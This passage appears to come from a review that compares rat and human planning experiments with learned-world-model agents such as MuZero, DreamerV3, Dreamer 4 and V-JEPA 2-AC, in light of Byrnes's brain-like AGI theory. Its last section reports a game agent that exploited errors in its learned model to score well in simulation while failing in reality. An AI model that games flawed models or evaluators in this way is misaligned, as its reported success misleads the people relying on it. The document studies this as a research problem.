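Imagined plans are easier to observe in the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex's outer folds that is important for memory. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can use their activity to estimate which location the rat's brain is representing. *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) reports recordings from rats that had stopped at a fork in a maze and were looking back and forth. The represented location moved ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other.

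This is the closest thing in animal recordings to a world model filling in a plan stub, and it fits Byrnes's claim that animals consider options one at a time. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, later found that activity could switch between two upcoming paths about every 125 milliseconds. That is close to Byrnes's estimate that a new thought takes about a tenth of a second to form. However, the switching follows a regular brain rhythm and occurs while rats are running, so the hippocampus may represent possible routes this way whether or not the animal is judging them.

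To support the idea that the brain proposes and judges routes separately, researchers would also need to find another circuit that does the judging. Van der Meer and Redish (2009), in *Covert expectation of reward in rat ventral striatum at decision points*, found a possible one in the lower part of the striatum. Some neurons there that fired when rats reached food also fired at the fork, before the rats had chosen. A value module would behave this way if it were responding to an imagined arrival at the food. But the recordings don't establish that the striatum was responding to the hippocampus, or that its response changed the rats' choices.

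When rats pause in a maze, their hippocampus often replays paths through it in rapid bursts. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) compared these replays with where the rats went next and found that they didn't predict the next choice. The replays were more often of places where the rats had found reward before and places they hadn't visited recently, which suggests that this kind of replay helps to preserve memories. Researchers therefore can't assume that a rat is weighing an option just because its brain represents a distant place.

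## Behavioural experiments: what happens to learned values when needs change

Behavioural experiments can test whether an animal's choice depends on what it expects to find, which recordings of a rat at a fork don't show. Experimenters teach an animal that a cue or an action leads to some outcome. They then change how much the outcome is worth to the animal, for example by making it thirsty, and watch what it does. If the animal has stored only a value, such as "pressing this lever is good", it will carry on as before. If it knows which outcome to expect and can evaluate that outcome afresh, its behaviour should change straight away.

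Experimenters usually run the test without delivering the outcome, because a single taste of it in the new state would let the subject start updating the stored value. The results show how rats and people behave. Inferring the underlying circuits from that behaviour requires interpretation, and several theories often fit the same result.

### Making a food repellent

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food, and the control group an aversion to the free food, by making the rats ill after they ate it. The two aversions were about equally strong, so a difference between the groups couldn't be due to illness in general. When the rats next had access to the lever, which now delivered nothing,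 those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session instead of on separate days, had the same result.

The rats became ill after eating, not after pressing the lever, so a stored value for pressing should not have changed. They must have remembered which food the lever produced. But they may have learned the food's new value by tasting it again rather than by inferring it. The aversion built up over several pairings with illness, so they had tasted the food after they began to dislike it. In later experiments, making rats ill after they drank a sugar solution reduced their pressing for it only if they had tasted the solution again before the test.

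After very long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for a food they no longer want. The usual explanation is habit: pressing has itself acquired value, so the rat no longer needs to think of the food. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) suggest another explanation, which they call defocusing, for responses to cues and perhaps for actions. With long training, the animal's prediction may blur from "this particular pellet" to "something tasty". An aversion to the pellet's exact taste would then not affect the prediction, and the animal would carry on while still expecting an outcome. Persistence after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence for a stored value than it first appears.

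### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the opposite and made a repellent cue attractive. Each time one metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, an implanted tube soon delivered a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. The tube was needed because rats usually won't drink anything so salty. A second lever predicted sugar water and a third predicted nothing. The 12 rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

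After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever much as before and still ignored the third one. Once their sodium levels had recovered, some of the repulsion returned, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

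A single stored value can't produce this result. Suppose the rat values the salt lever at −0.8, and that salt is worth +0.9 to it in the new state. With a learning rate of 0.2, each taste closes a fifth of the gap:

value after the first taste = −0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 − (−0.8)) = −0.46

The next two tastes bring the value to −0.19 and +0.03, so the rat should avoid the lever three times before first approaching it. In the real test the rat tasted nothing, so it had no reason to approach.

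Now suppose the rat has learned a separate forecast, "salt, 0.9", and an innate rule multiplies this forecast by a weight that depends on the body's sodium. When sodium is normal, a weight of about −0.89 gives the lever a value of −0.8. When sodium is low, the weight changes to +1 and the lever's value immediately becomes +0.9, although the forecast has not changed.

| Point in the new state | Single stored value | Salt forecast read by an innate rule |
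|---|---|---|
| First sight of the lever | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| After one taste | −0.46 | +0.9 |
| After two tastes | −0.19 | +0.9 |
| After three tastes | +0.03 | +0.9 |

In Byrnes's account, the rat's learned guess at valence is still negative when the lever appears, but the Steering Subsystem overrides the guess because a Thought Assessor forecasts salt. The experiment's result is good evidence that rats represent what a cue predicts separately from how good the predicted thing is.

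The experiment is weaker evidence about where the innate rule is. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The largest increase was in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, when rats short of sodium also saw the salt lever. Byrnes's proposal requires the rule to be in the hypothalamus or brainstem. This measurement can't show whether the accumbens took part in the calculation or received the result from one of those regions.

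### When rats have to taste first

In other experiments, rats fail at what looks like a very similar problem. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with both devices disconnected. Sugar water is much more useful than pellets to a thirsty rat, yet the rats didn't favour the lever. Another group had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training, and these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

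Psychologists call this incentive learning. The animal has to experience the outcome in the new state before the new value affects what it does. The same is true when a need weakens. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats trained to press for pellets while hungry pressed just as much when less hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state.

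Rats seemed to know that salt is good when they are short of salt, but not that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. To explain the difference, Byrnes (2024) proposes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that a bodily need can change behaviour in two ways. The first is by changing the learned guess at valence. A rat that has drunk sugar water while thirsty has learned that it is good in that state, so the guess rises when the rat is thirsty and thinks of the lever. The second is through forecasts of specific bodily events, such as a salty taste. The need doesn't change these forecasts, but it changes how the Steering Subsystem responds to them.

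In the salt experiment, the rats had no relevant experience, so Byrnes thinks the second way produced the reversal. It failed with sugar water because the thought of pressing the lever didn't produce a strong enough forecast of drinking. The rat's cortex could predict that sugar water was coming, and its innate circuits already treated drinking as good when the rat was thirsty. But those circuits receive information about thoughts only through the scores, and none of the scores indicated that a drink was coming.

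#### A few seconds can make the difference

Byrnes suggests that the forecast reaches the innate circuits in one experiment and not in the other mainly because the delays differ. The salt arrived in the rat's mouth at the moment the lever withdrew. To get sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser, open its flap and start drinking. Byrnes proposes that forecasts of bodily events fade much faster than valence does when an outcome is a few steps away. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecast of taste halves every second, while the valence guess halves every minute. After a five-second delay, the forecast has about 3% of its strength left and the valence guess about 94%.

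In one of Balleine's early studies, rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to reach the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but often opened the flap. A change in hunger immediately affected the action closest to the food, but not the more distant one. The smell of food at the flap could have caused this, but a later experiment examined the role of distance more systematically. Tasting the food beforehand had only a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results, and a larger effect on actions further from the food.

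Robinson and Berridge explain the contrast differently. In their view, a distinctive cue can acquire a new value at once, while decisions about actions often depend on remembered experience of the outcome. The flap is a problem for a strict version of this view, because opening it is an action.

Byrnes also uses a story from Dickinson's life. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon, later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, the distant thought of watermelon had kept its good valence but was too weak to trigger the forecast of nausea.

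In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After the gagging, even the distant idea of watermelon would have made Dickinson's stomach churn, so at least some bodily forecasts extend further in people than the story suggests. One of his two possible explanations is that the brain has several nausea predictors and one group can teach another. Both are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because Byrnes can now explain a bodily forecast whether or not it fades quickly.

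#### Salt water behind a door

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues seems at first to be evidence against Byrnes. The rats had to walk to a drink, but sodium shortage still changed how much they pressed a lever, without any new tasting. In Byrnes's simplified description of the design, salt water was behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the other half, the lever opened the plain-water door.

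The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and gave the rats a craving for salt. Rats whose lever used to open the salt-water door pressed it as often as the other group did, though they should have pressed more if they were planning to get salt water. How much the rats pressed depended on their need for salt and on how often they had tasted salt water during training.

Byrnes infers that the cage itself had come to predict salt, with no delay. In rats short of sodium, this prediction produced positive valence for almost anything they thought of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. His explanation fits the equal pressing well. It also means that a rat can behave sensibly after its needs change without planning.

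### Other explanations of the reversal

Four years before the salt experiment, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, described a model that predicts the reversal. It keeps the stored value but adjusts it, when the animal meets the cue again, by a factor κ (kappa) that represents the state of the body and brain. Leaving out later rewards, the version for salt is:

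value now = stored value + ln κ

When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and ln κ is 0, so the value remains −0.8. If sodium shortage raises κ to about 5.5, ln κ is 1.7 and the value becomes +0.9. But adding 1.7 would also raise the value of the third lever, which predicted nothing, from 0 to 1.7, and the rats still ignored that lever. κ must therefore apply only to cues for salt, so the brain must have a record of which cues predict salt.

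*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies a related approach to salt. The approach gives a learning agent a drive that measures how far the body is from its ideal state. Reward can then be how much an outcome reduces that distance. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful of salt adds 3. At a level of 6, the mouthful reduces the distance from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. At a level of 10, it increases the distance from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3. An agent that can predict how much salt a lever will bring can use this rule to evaluate the lever in a state it has never experienced.

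Dayan and Berridge also consider Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory regions as the thing it predicts. The lever would then act on the rat's brain a little like salt. This could explain why more than 80% of the rats licked their lips or paws at the sight of the lever, as they would at a pleasant taste. Stimulus substitution differs from Byrnes's account mainly in that the innate circuits would receive something like a sensation instead of a score.

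Byrnes raises a more ordinary possibility, that the rats' valence guess might have generalised from past experience. They had probably been slightly short of salt at times, and their feed had probably tasted slightly salty. Something similar seems to happen with very dilute sugar water. Thirsty rats don't need to taste it first, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes doubts that such generalisation explains the salt result but thinks it is worth checking.

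All these explanations require the rat to know that the lever predicts salt, and a single stored value can't provide that knowledge. They disagree about what happens to the knowledge next, and the salt experiment doesn't favour Byrnes's version over the others. Repeating the experiment with a gap of a few seconds between the lever and the salt would test his version more specifically, because he should expect the reversal to weaken sharply.

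Calling the rats' behaviour "model-based" can also mislead. Dayan and Berridge use the term because the rats predicted a particular taste. But they point out that a planner that judged each imagined path by the remembered value of its outcome would have found only disgust, since the rats had no memory of this solution tasting good. Byrnes reserves "model" for what the cortex learns, and describes the rule about salt as innate circuitry that predicts nothing. On his account, the world model predicted salt and the rule made salt good now that the rats needed it, so neither could have produced the reversal alone.

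### Inferring value through a chain of cues

The salt experiment changed the value of something the cue predicted directly. Sensory preconditioning tests whether an animal can work out a value by combining two facts it learned separately. Rats first hear two pairs of neutral sounds, A then B and C then D, and learn to link the sounds in each pair. Later, only B comes with food, so neither A nor C should have a stored value of its own. If the rat expects B after A with a probability of 0.8, and B is worth 0.9, it can infer a value of 0.72 for A and zero for C.

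Rats do go to the food port more for A than for C. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012) found in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* that this preference depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Without it, rats could still use a value they had learned directly, but not one they had to infer. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports the same pattern. Rats with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex responded about equally to A and C, but still responded more to B than to D.

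The normal rats might instead have preferred A because it had a stored value of its own. When B came with food, it could have reminded them of A, and the food could then have given A that value. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* by devaluing the food. Rats then responded less to A, which wouldn't be expected if they were relying on a stored value for A.

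Hart and colleagues also found that the rats needed their orbitofrontal cortex while they were learning that A leads to B, before any food was involved. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, recorded from this region in 21 rats and found that its neurons encoded the pairings of sounds at this stage, so it can't be purely a value module. By the end of training, it also responded strongly to predictions of reward. Byrnes would expect a cortical region to hold part of the world model, but he would need to explain the reward responses as either part of that model or an effect of valence.

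Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, used the same procedure to show that dopamine helps rats link neutral sounds. In a follow-up, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) argue against the explanation that stimulating dopamine neurons had simply made one of the sounds attractive. They point out that most stimulation studies don't test learning under conditions in which the brain would produce a prediction error by itself. They conclude that under such conditions, bursts of dopamine don't simply add value to the preceding cues.

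### The human two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task in 2011 to separate stored values from planning in people. On each trial, a participant chose between two options. One led to a first pair of new options 70% of the time and to a second pair 30% of the time, and the other had the reverse odds. The participant then chose an option from the new pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

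Trials with an unusual transition help distinguish the two methods. Suppose the left option unexpectedly leads to the second pair, and the participant wins. Someone who relies on a stored value for "left" will choose left again, because it was followed by a win. Someone who uses a model will be more likely to choose right, because right usually leads to the second pair. The 17 participants' choices showed both patterns, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods. Prediction-error signals in the lower striatum also reflected both methods, although many researchers had expected only stored values there.

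Later work weakened this conclusion. In 2015, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed with simulations that an agent can produce the "planning" pattern without looking ahead, by learning a habit such as "if the last win came from the second pair, choose right". In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people who received clearer instructions behaved as if they were using a model almost all the time. They also showed with simulations that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix planning with habit.

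The percentage of "model-based" choices in this task is therefore a poor measure of how a brain divides control between model-based and model-free systems. Byrnes would also object to the division itself, because he considers a habit such as biting one's nails and a plan such as going to buy sweets to be thoughts in the same world model. In his account, they differ in whether the person is also thinking about the consequences.

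### Is human planning mostly social habit?

One critic of Byrnes's theory argues that people rarely plan by searching a model of the wider world. In Byrnes's example, a man who wants cake orders one for next week. The critic likes cake just as much but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, and suspects that people who do so learned the habit from others. Similarly, most school leavers who compare colleges do so because people around them do at that age. Over many generations, people copied the habits of those who succeeded, so the surviving habits look planned. The critic also doubts that a brain could learn from experience that ordering leads to cake, because the cake arrives a week after the order.

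Sensory preconditioning is evidence against the strongest form of this argument. The rats combined two links that no other rat had shown them. People can do this too. *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* reports that participants predicted rewards from cues that had never directly preceded one. Social custom can't explain a preference between arbitrary cues in a laboratory. The salt experiment is less relevant than it seems because, if Byrnes is right, an innate rule produced behaviour that planning might otherwise explain.

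The two-step task suggests a way to separate what people learn socially from how they use it. Participants learned much of the task's structure from instructions, and clearer instructions made their choices look more like planning. They used the model they got from other people to make choices that nobody had demonstrated. Similarly, someone who hears that the bakery needs a week's notice can use that fact in her own plans without having to discover the delay by trial and error.

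However, these experiments all involve short chains of events, most lasting seconds. The critic accepts that people deal well with their immediate surroundings, and is arguing about plans that take weeks or years. Incentive learning gives that argument some support, because even a short walk to a dispenser stopped rats from acting on a new need. If innate drives affect distant plans only weakly, custom could well supply much of the remaining motivation.

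Devaluation could in principle test this in people as well. Suppose a student is applying to law schools, like all her friends, and learns that the job she wanted no longer exists. We would expect her to reconsider her applications before her friends do if she was planning, but to keep applying until the people around her stop if she was following a custom.

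## Built systems: agents with a learned world model and a source of value

Engineers have built agents that combine a learned model with something that scores its predictions. These systems can show whether an agent works without one of the separations that Byrnes assumes, although they can't show how a brain works.

The agents get their values in different ways. MuZero learns only what helps it predict reward and choose moves. The Dreamer agents learn to predict what they will observe, then practise on those predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC has no reward, and picks actions that should make its camera view match a picture someone has given it.

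### MuZero: a model of what matters for the score

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, plays games without knowing the rules in advance. It has three learned functions:

s[0] = h(observations so far)

r[k], s[k] = g(s[k−1], a[k])

p[k], v[k] = f(s[k])

In MuZero, the function h turns recent screens or board positions into an internal state. The function g takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next state. The function f takes a state and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the state's value. MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of imagined moves, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It favours the moves that the search visited most.

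To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of real play, feeds the real actions through g for K = 5 steps, and compares the outputs with what happened:

loss = sum over k = 0 to K of (reward error + value error + policy error) + c × (sum of squared weights)

The target for r is the reward the agent received. The target for v is the result of the game or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus the value that the search later estimated. The target for p is the move probabilities produced by the search. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

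MuZero's loss has no term for predicting the screen, so its internal state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw it. If a world model is something that predicts observations, MuZero barely has one. An agent trained this way would represent an angry colleague at the café only if his anger affected its reward or its choices.

In Go, MuZero still slightly outperformed AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best previous model-free agent in 42 of them. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its training objective with model-free Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and reached a much lower score.

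MuZero drops the assumption that prediction is learned separately from value, but the two don't necessarily conflict. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* describes a version with an added decoder, which learns to reconstruct the observation from the internal state. This version scored somewhat higher than the original in Go, Gomoku and Ms. Pacman and slightly lower in Breakout and Pong. At least in these games, the same network could learn to represent observations with little or no loss in playing strength.

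### Value equivalence: wrong about the world, right about the plan

A model can be wrong about the world and still be perfectly good for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this happens. Planning repeatedly applies an update (the Bellman update) that estimates the value of a situation from what comes next:

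updated value = average of (r + γ × v(next situation))

The average covers the actions a given policy would take and the situations that could follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions v, if they produce the same updates for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose a café plays jazz half the time and is silent otherwise. One model predicts this correctly, while another predicts jazz every time. If a customer values jazz and silence at 1 each, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, going to the café has a value of 0.9 under both models. For a customer who values jazz at 0 and silence at 2, the value is 0.9 under the correct model and 0 under the other, so the models are equivalent only for the first customer.

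Adding policies and value functions rules out more wrong models. With ten situations and four actions, a model that gives the probability of each next situation has 360 free parameters. Four sufficiently different policies and five independent value functions leave at most 200. With ten independent value functions, no free parameters are left and only the true model remains.

Grimm and colleagues see the remaining freedom as an advantage, because a small network can't represent everything and should use its capacity for what affects value. They prove that the model that best predicts what happens next overall can be wrong about value, even when another model of the same size would get value exactly right. For example, a network that predicts every raindrop on the café window might have no capacity left to predict the opening hours. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, also presents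 the ability to ignore what is irrelevant to the task as the main benefit.

The disadvantage appears when values change. Imagine a MuZero-like rat for which strong salt and a bitter taste have always been equally bad. Its model could treat them as the same without any loss. If its body then ran short of sodium, the rat could not tell from its model which lever led to salt. The real rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment approached the salt lever at once, so their brains had kept a distinction that had made little difference to value until then. An agent whose needs or instructions will change has a reason to learn more about the world than its present values require.

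### Dreamer: practice inside predicted futures

The Dreamer agents learn to predict observations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. It remains a common reference point. For example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn inside a compact world model.

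DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic and an actor. At each step the world model guesses its next internal description of the scene, then sees the real screen and forms a description from that. Call the guess p and the later description q. The training loss is:

world-model loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation

prediction = −ln P(observation) − ln P(reward) − ln P(whether the episode continues)

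dynamics = max(1, KL[q ‖ p]), which trains only p

representation = max(1, KL[q ‖ p]), which trains only q

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The dynamics term makes the guess more accurate, and the representation term makes the descriptions easier to guess. Without other constraints, the network could make guessing trivial by describing every scene the same way. The floor of 1 makes this less likely because it switches these terms off once they are small, so that training focuses on the prediction term.

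The actor and critic then learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps. The critic learns to predict R, an estimate of total future reward:

R[t] = r[t] + γ·c[t]·((1 − λ)·v[t] + λ·R[t+1])

critic loss = −ln P(R[t])

Here r is the imagined reward, v is the critic's own estimate, and c falls to 0 when the episode ends. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target relies on later imagined steps instead of the critic. The actor's loss is:

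actor loss = −((R[t] − v[t]) / max(1, S)) × ln P(action) − η × entropy

The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better in imagination than the critic predicted. Scaling by S, the typical range of returns, keeps games with huge scores from producing huge updates. The entropy term rewards the actor for varying its actions, so it keeps exploring.

With γ at 0.997, an agent that received the same reward at every step would get only about 5% of its discounted total within the 16 imagined steps. The critic, which is the learned value function, has to estimate the other 95%, so it contributes much more than the world model's predictions to how good a plan looks.

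#### When does Dreamer plan?

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Dreamer's method background planning. Dreamer does its imagining during training, and in the real game its actor outputs an action without searching. An earlier agent, PlaNet, searched through possible actions each time it had to act. A person who worked like Dreamer would weigh up the café and the gym overnight, then walk to one of them the next day without thinking about it. In Byrnes's theory, by contrast, the judge is active at the moment of choice and can drop a bad thought before the person acts on it.

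#### How DreamerV3 performed

Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free method, across more than 150 tasks in eight domains. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a specially designed series of lessons. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires a chain of 12 items, including several tools. Each DreamerV3 agent in the experiment trained on a single graphics processor for nine days, and all of them found at least one diamond within 100 million steps.

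*TransDreamerV3* (2025) states that DreamerV3 completes the diamond task only occasionally, possibly because its memory is too short. This can be consistent with the claim that DreamerV3 has found diamonds, since an agent can find one at some point in training and still fail in most episodes.

In the experiment most relevant to the separation assumptions, Hafner and colleagues prevented either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction errors from shaping the world model's representations on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so prediction without much help from value can provide a good basis for choosing actions. However, the separation is incomplete in the standard version of the agent, because reward prediction still shapes its representations.

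### Dreamer 4: keeping wishes out of the forecast

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. Its training has three phases.

First, the world model learns to restore frames to which the researchers have added noise. In its simplest form the loss is:

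loss = (0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖predicted clean frame − actual clean frame‖²

The "frames" are compressed representations of video images, and τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame. The weight reduces the influence of very noisy frames, because the network can learn little from them. A second term trains the network to take larger steps, so it can generate each new frame in four steps instead of dozens.

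In the second phase, the network also learns to predict the player's actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead:

added loss = −sum of ln P(action at t+n) − sum of ln P(reward at t+n), for n = 0 to 8

The researchers add "agent" inputs that specify which of 20 tasks the network should attempt. These inputs receive information from the rest of the network but send none to the parts that predict the video. The model's forecasts can therefore depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its task. Hafner and colleagues consider this restriction crucial for avoiding confusion about causes. Without it, the model might learn that diamonds are more likely to appear when the task is to get them.

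In the third phase, the world model stays frozen while a policy and a value function learn from imagined play. The value function uses the same kind of target R as before. The policy loss uses only whether each action was better or worse than expected:

policy loss = 0.5 × average of ln P(action) over worse actions − 0.5 × average of ln P(action) over better actions + 0.3 × KL[policy ‖ earlier policy]

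The last term keeps the agent close to the policy it had copied from human players.

This is the clearest engineered version of the rule that value must not alter prediction, but freezing isn't strictly necessary. Hafner and colleagues report that, as long as training also continues on the prediction losses, updating the whole network gives a small extra benefit but takes more computation.

Hafner and colleagues also found that value can affect prediction through the choice of data. To give the agent enough examples of success, they selected half of the training sequences to show a player completing one of the tasks. They trained the world model's predictions only on the other half, an unselected sample, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". Suppose players find iron in 10% of the tunnels they dig, and the selected half contains only successful tunnels. A model trained on both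 halves would see iron in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55% of tunnels. It would expect success far too often, even with no reward in its loss. The same might happen to an animal that mostly goes where it expects good things, so separate training signals don't by themselves guarantee unbiased beliefs.

In 1,000 hour-long episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and reached a diamond 0.7% of the time. Another agent, which used the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 to copy human players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

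The researchers also tested the world model by letting a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. That earlier model tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's memory still covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its simulated inventory sometimes change.

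It learned most of what it knew without information about actions. When the researchers supplied the keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions of what an action would do kept, on two measures of image accuracy, at least 85% of the improvement gained from having all the actions. This resembles Byrnes's picture of a cortex that learns mostly from what it senses, although a game is far simpler than the real world.

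### V-JEPA 2-AC: distance to a picture

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm. It comes from the same line of work as LeCun's proposal but lacks the drives and critic he proposed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this family of models as a move away from reconstructing every detail and towards predicting what is predictable and relevant.

According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an encoder first learns from ordinary video to turn images into lists of numbers. The researchers then freeze it and train a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no record of the task or of whether the robot succeeded. If z is the encoder's representation of a frame, the loss is:

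loss = average of ‖predicted z[k+1] − actual z[k+1]‖ + ‖z predicted two steps ahead − actual z‖

The bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The second term trains the predictor to predict from its own output, so that small errors grow more slowly.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system then looks for the actions that minimise:

energy = ‖predicted z after the actions − z of the goal picture‖

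The robot samples hundreds of possible actions, keeps the best, samples again near those, and repeats. Like the agent in LeCun's proposal, it makes a new plan after each action.

In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm reached its target in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. A comparison system, Octo, which had learned to copy human operators, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and never grasped the box, and it picked up and placed the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference on the cup is large.

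Without a value function, the system has trouble with tasks that require it to move away from the goal first. Suppose the goal picture shows a cup on a shelf, and the arm is already near the shelf. Going down to fetch the cup makes the view less like the picture, so a planner that looks one step ahead won't choose it. For the placing tasks, the researchers therefore supplied two extra pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and fixed how many steps the robot spent on each. A learned value function could have served the same purpose by assigning a high value to holding the cup, since that tends to lead to success.

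### Which separations survive

| Assumption | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction is learned apart from value | No | Mostly | Fully in the last phase, partly before | Yes, as it learns no values |
| The rule that defines success is safe from learning | Yes, but a learned copy scores imagined moves | Same as MuZero | Same as MuZero | Yes, a written formula |
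| Proposing is apart from judging | Two outputs of one network | Separate actor and critic | Separate policy and value outputs | Random sampling proposes and the formula judges |
| The fixed rule sees thoughts only through set scores | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart | No, it reads the whole prediction |

All four differ most from Byrnes's account in the last row. MuZero and the Dreamer agents evaluate imagined states with a learned reward predictor, never with the real reward function. V-JEPA 2-AC applies a fixed rule to its predictions, but the rule compares all of the roughly 360,000 numbers in the predicted representation with those of the goal. This works because the encoder is frozen, so each number keeps its meaning. Byrnes introduced the scorecard because a cortex that keeps learning can't provide an innate rule with such stable inputs.

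When Byrnes finished the first edition of his series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he compared brain-like AGI to an actor-critic agent with a "multi-dimensional value function". None of these agents has one. Dreamer 4 can value a situation differently for each of its 20 tasks, but it doesn't make separate forecasts of sweetness, pain and company for another rule to weigh. These agents' successes are therefore good evidence that learned models and learned values work together, but almost no evidence about multi-dimensional value functions.

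### How a planner exploits mistakes

The more plans an agent considers, the more it tends to overestimate the value of the one it chooses. Suppose many plans are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. When the model had very little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, no better than acting at random. It had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from completing a shot, which didn't work in the real game. Making the model more random made such tricks unreliable. The agent then survived for only 918 steps in the model, but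 for 1,092 in the real game.

MuZero's results contain a weaker hint of the same problem. In Go, its play kept improving when it searched for about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) cites evidence that MuZero's imagined transitions can diverge considerably from real ones. But levelling off isn't the same as exploitation, and it could also mean that planning had little left to improve.

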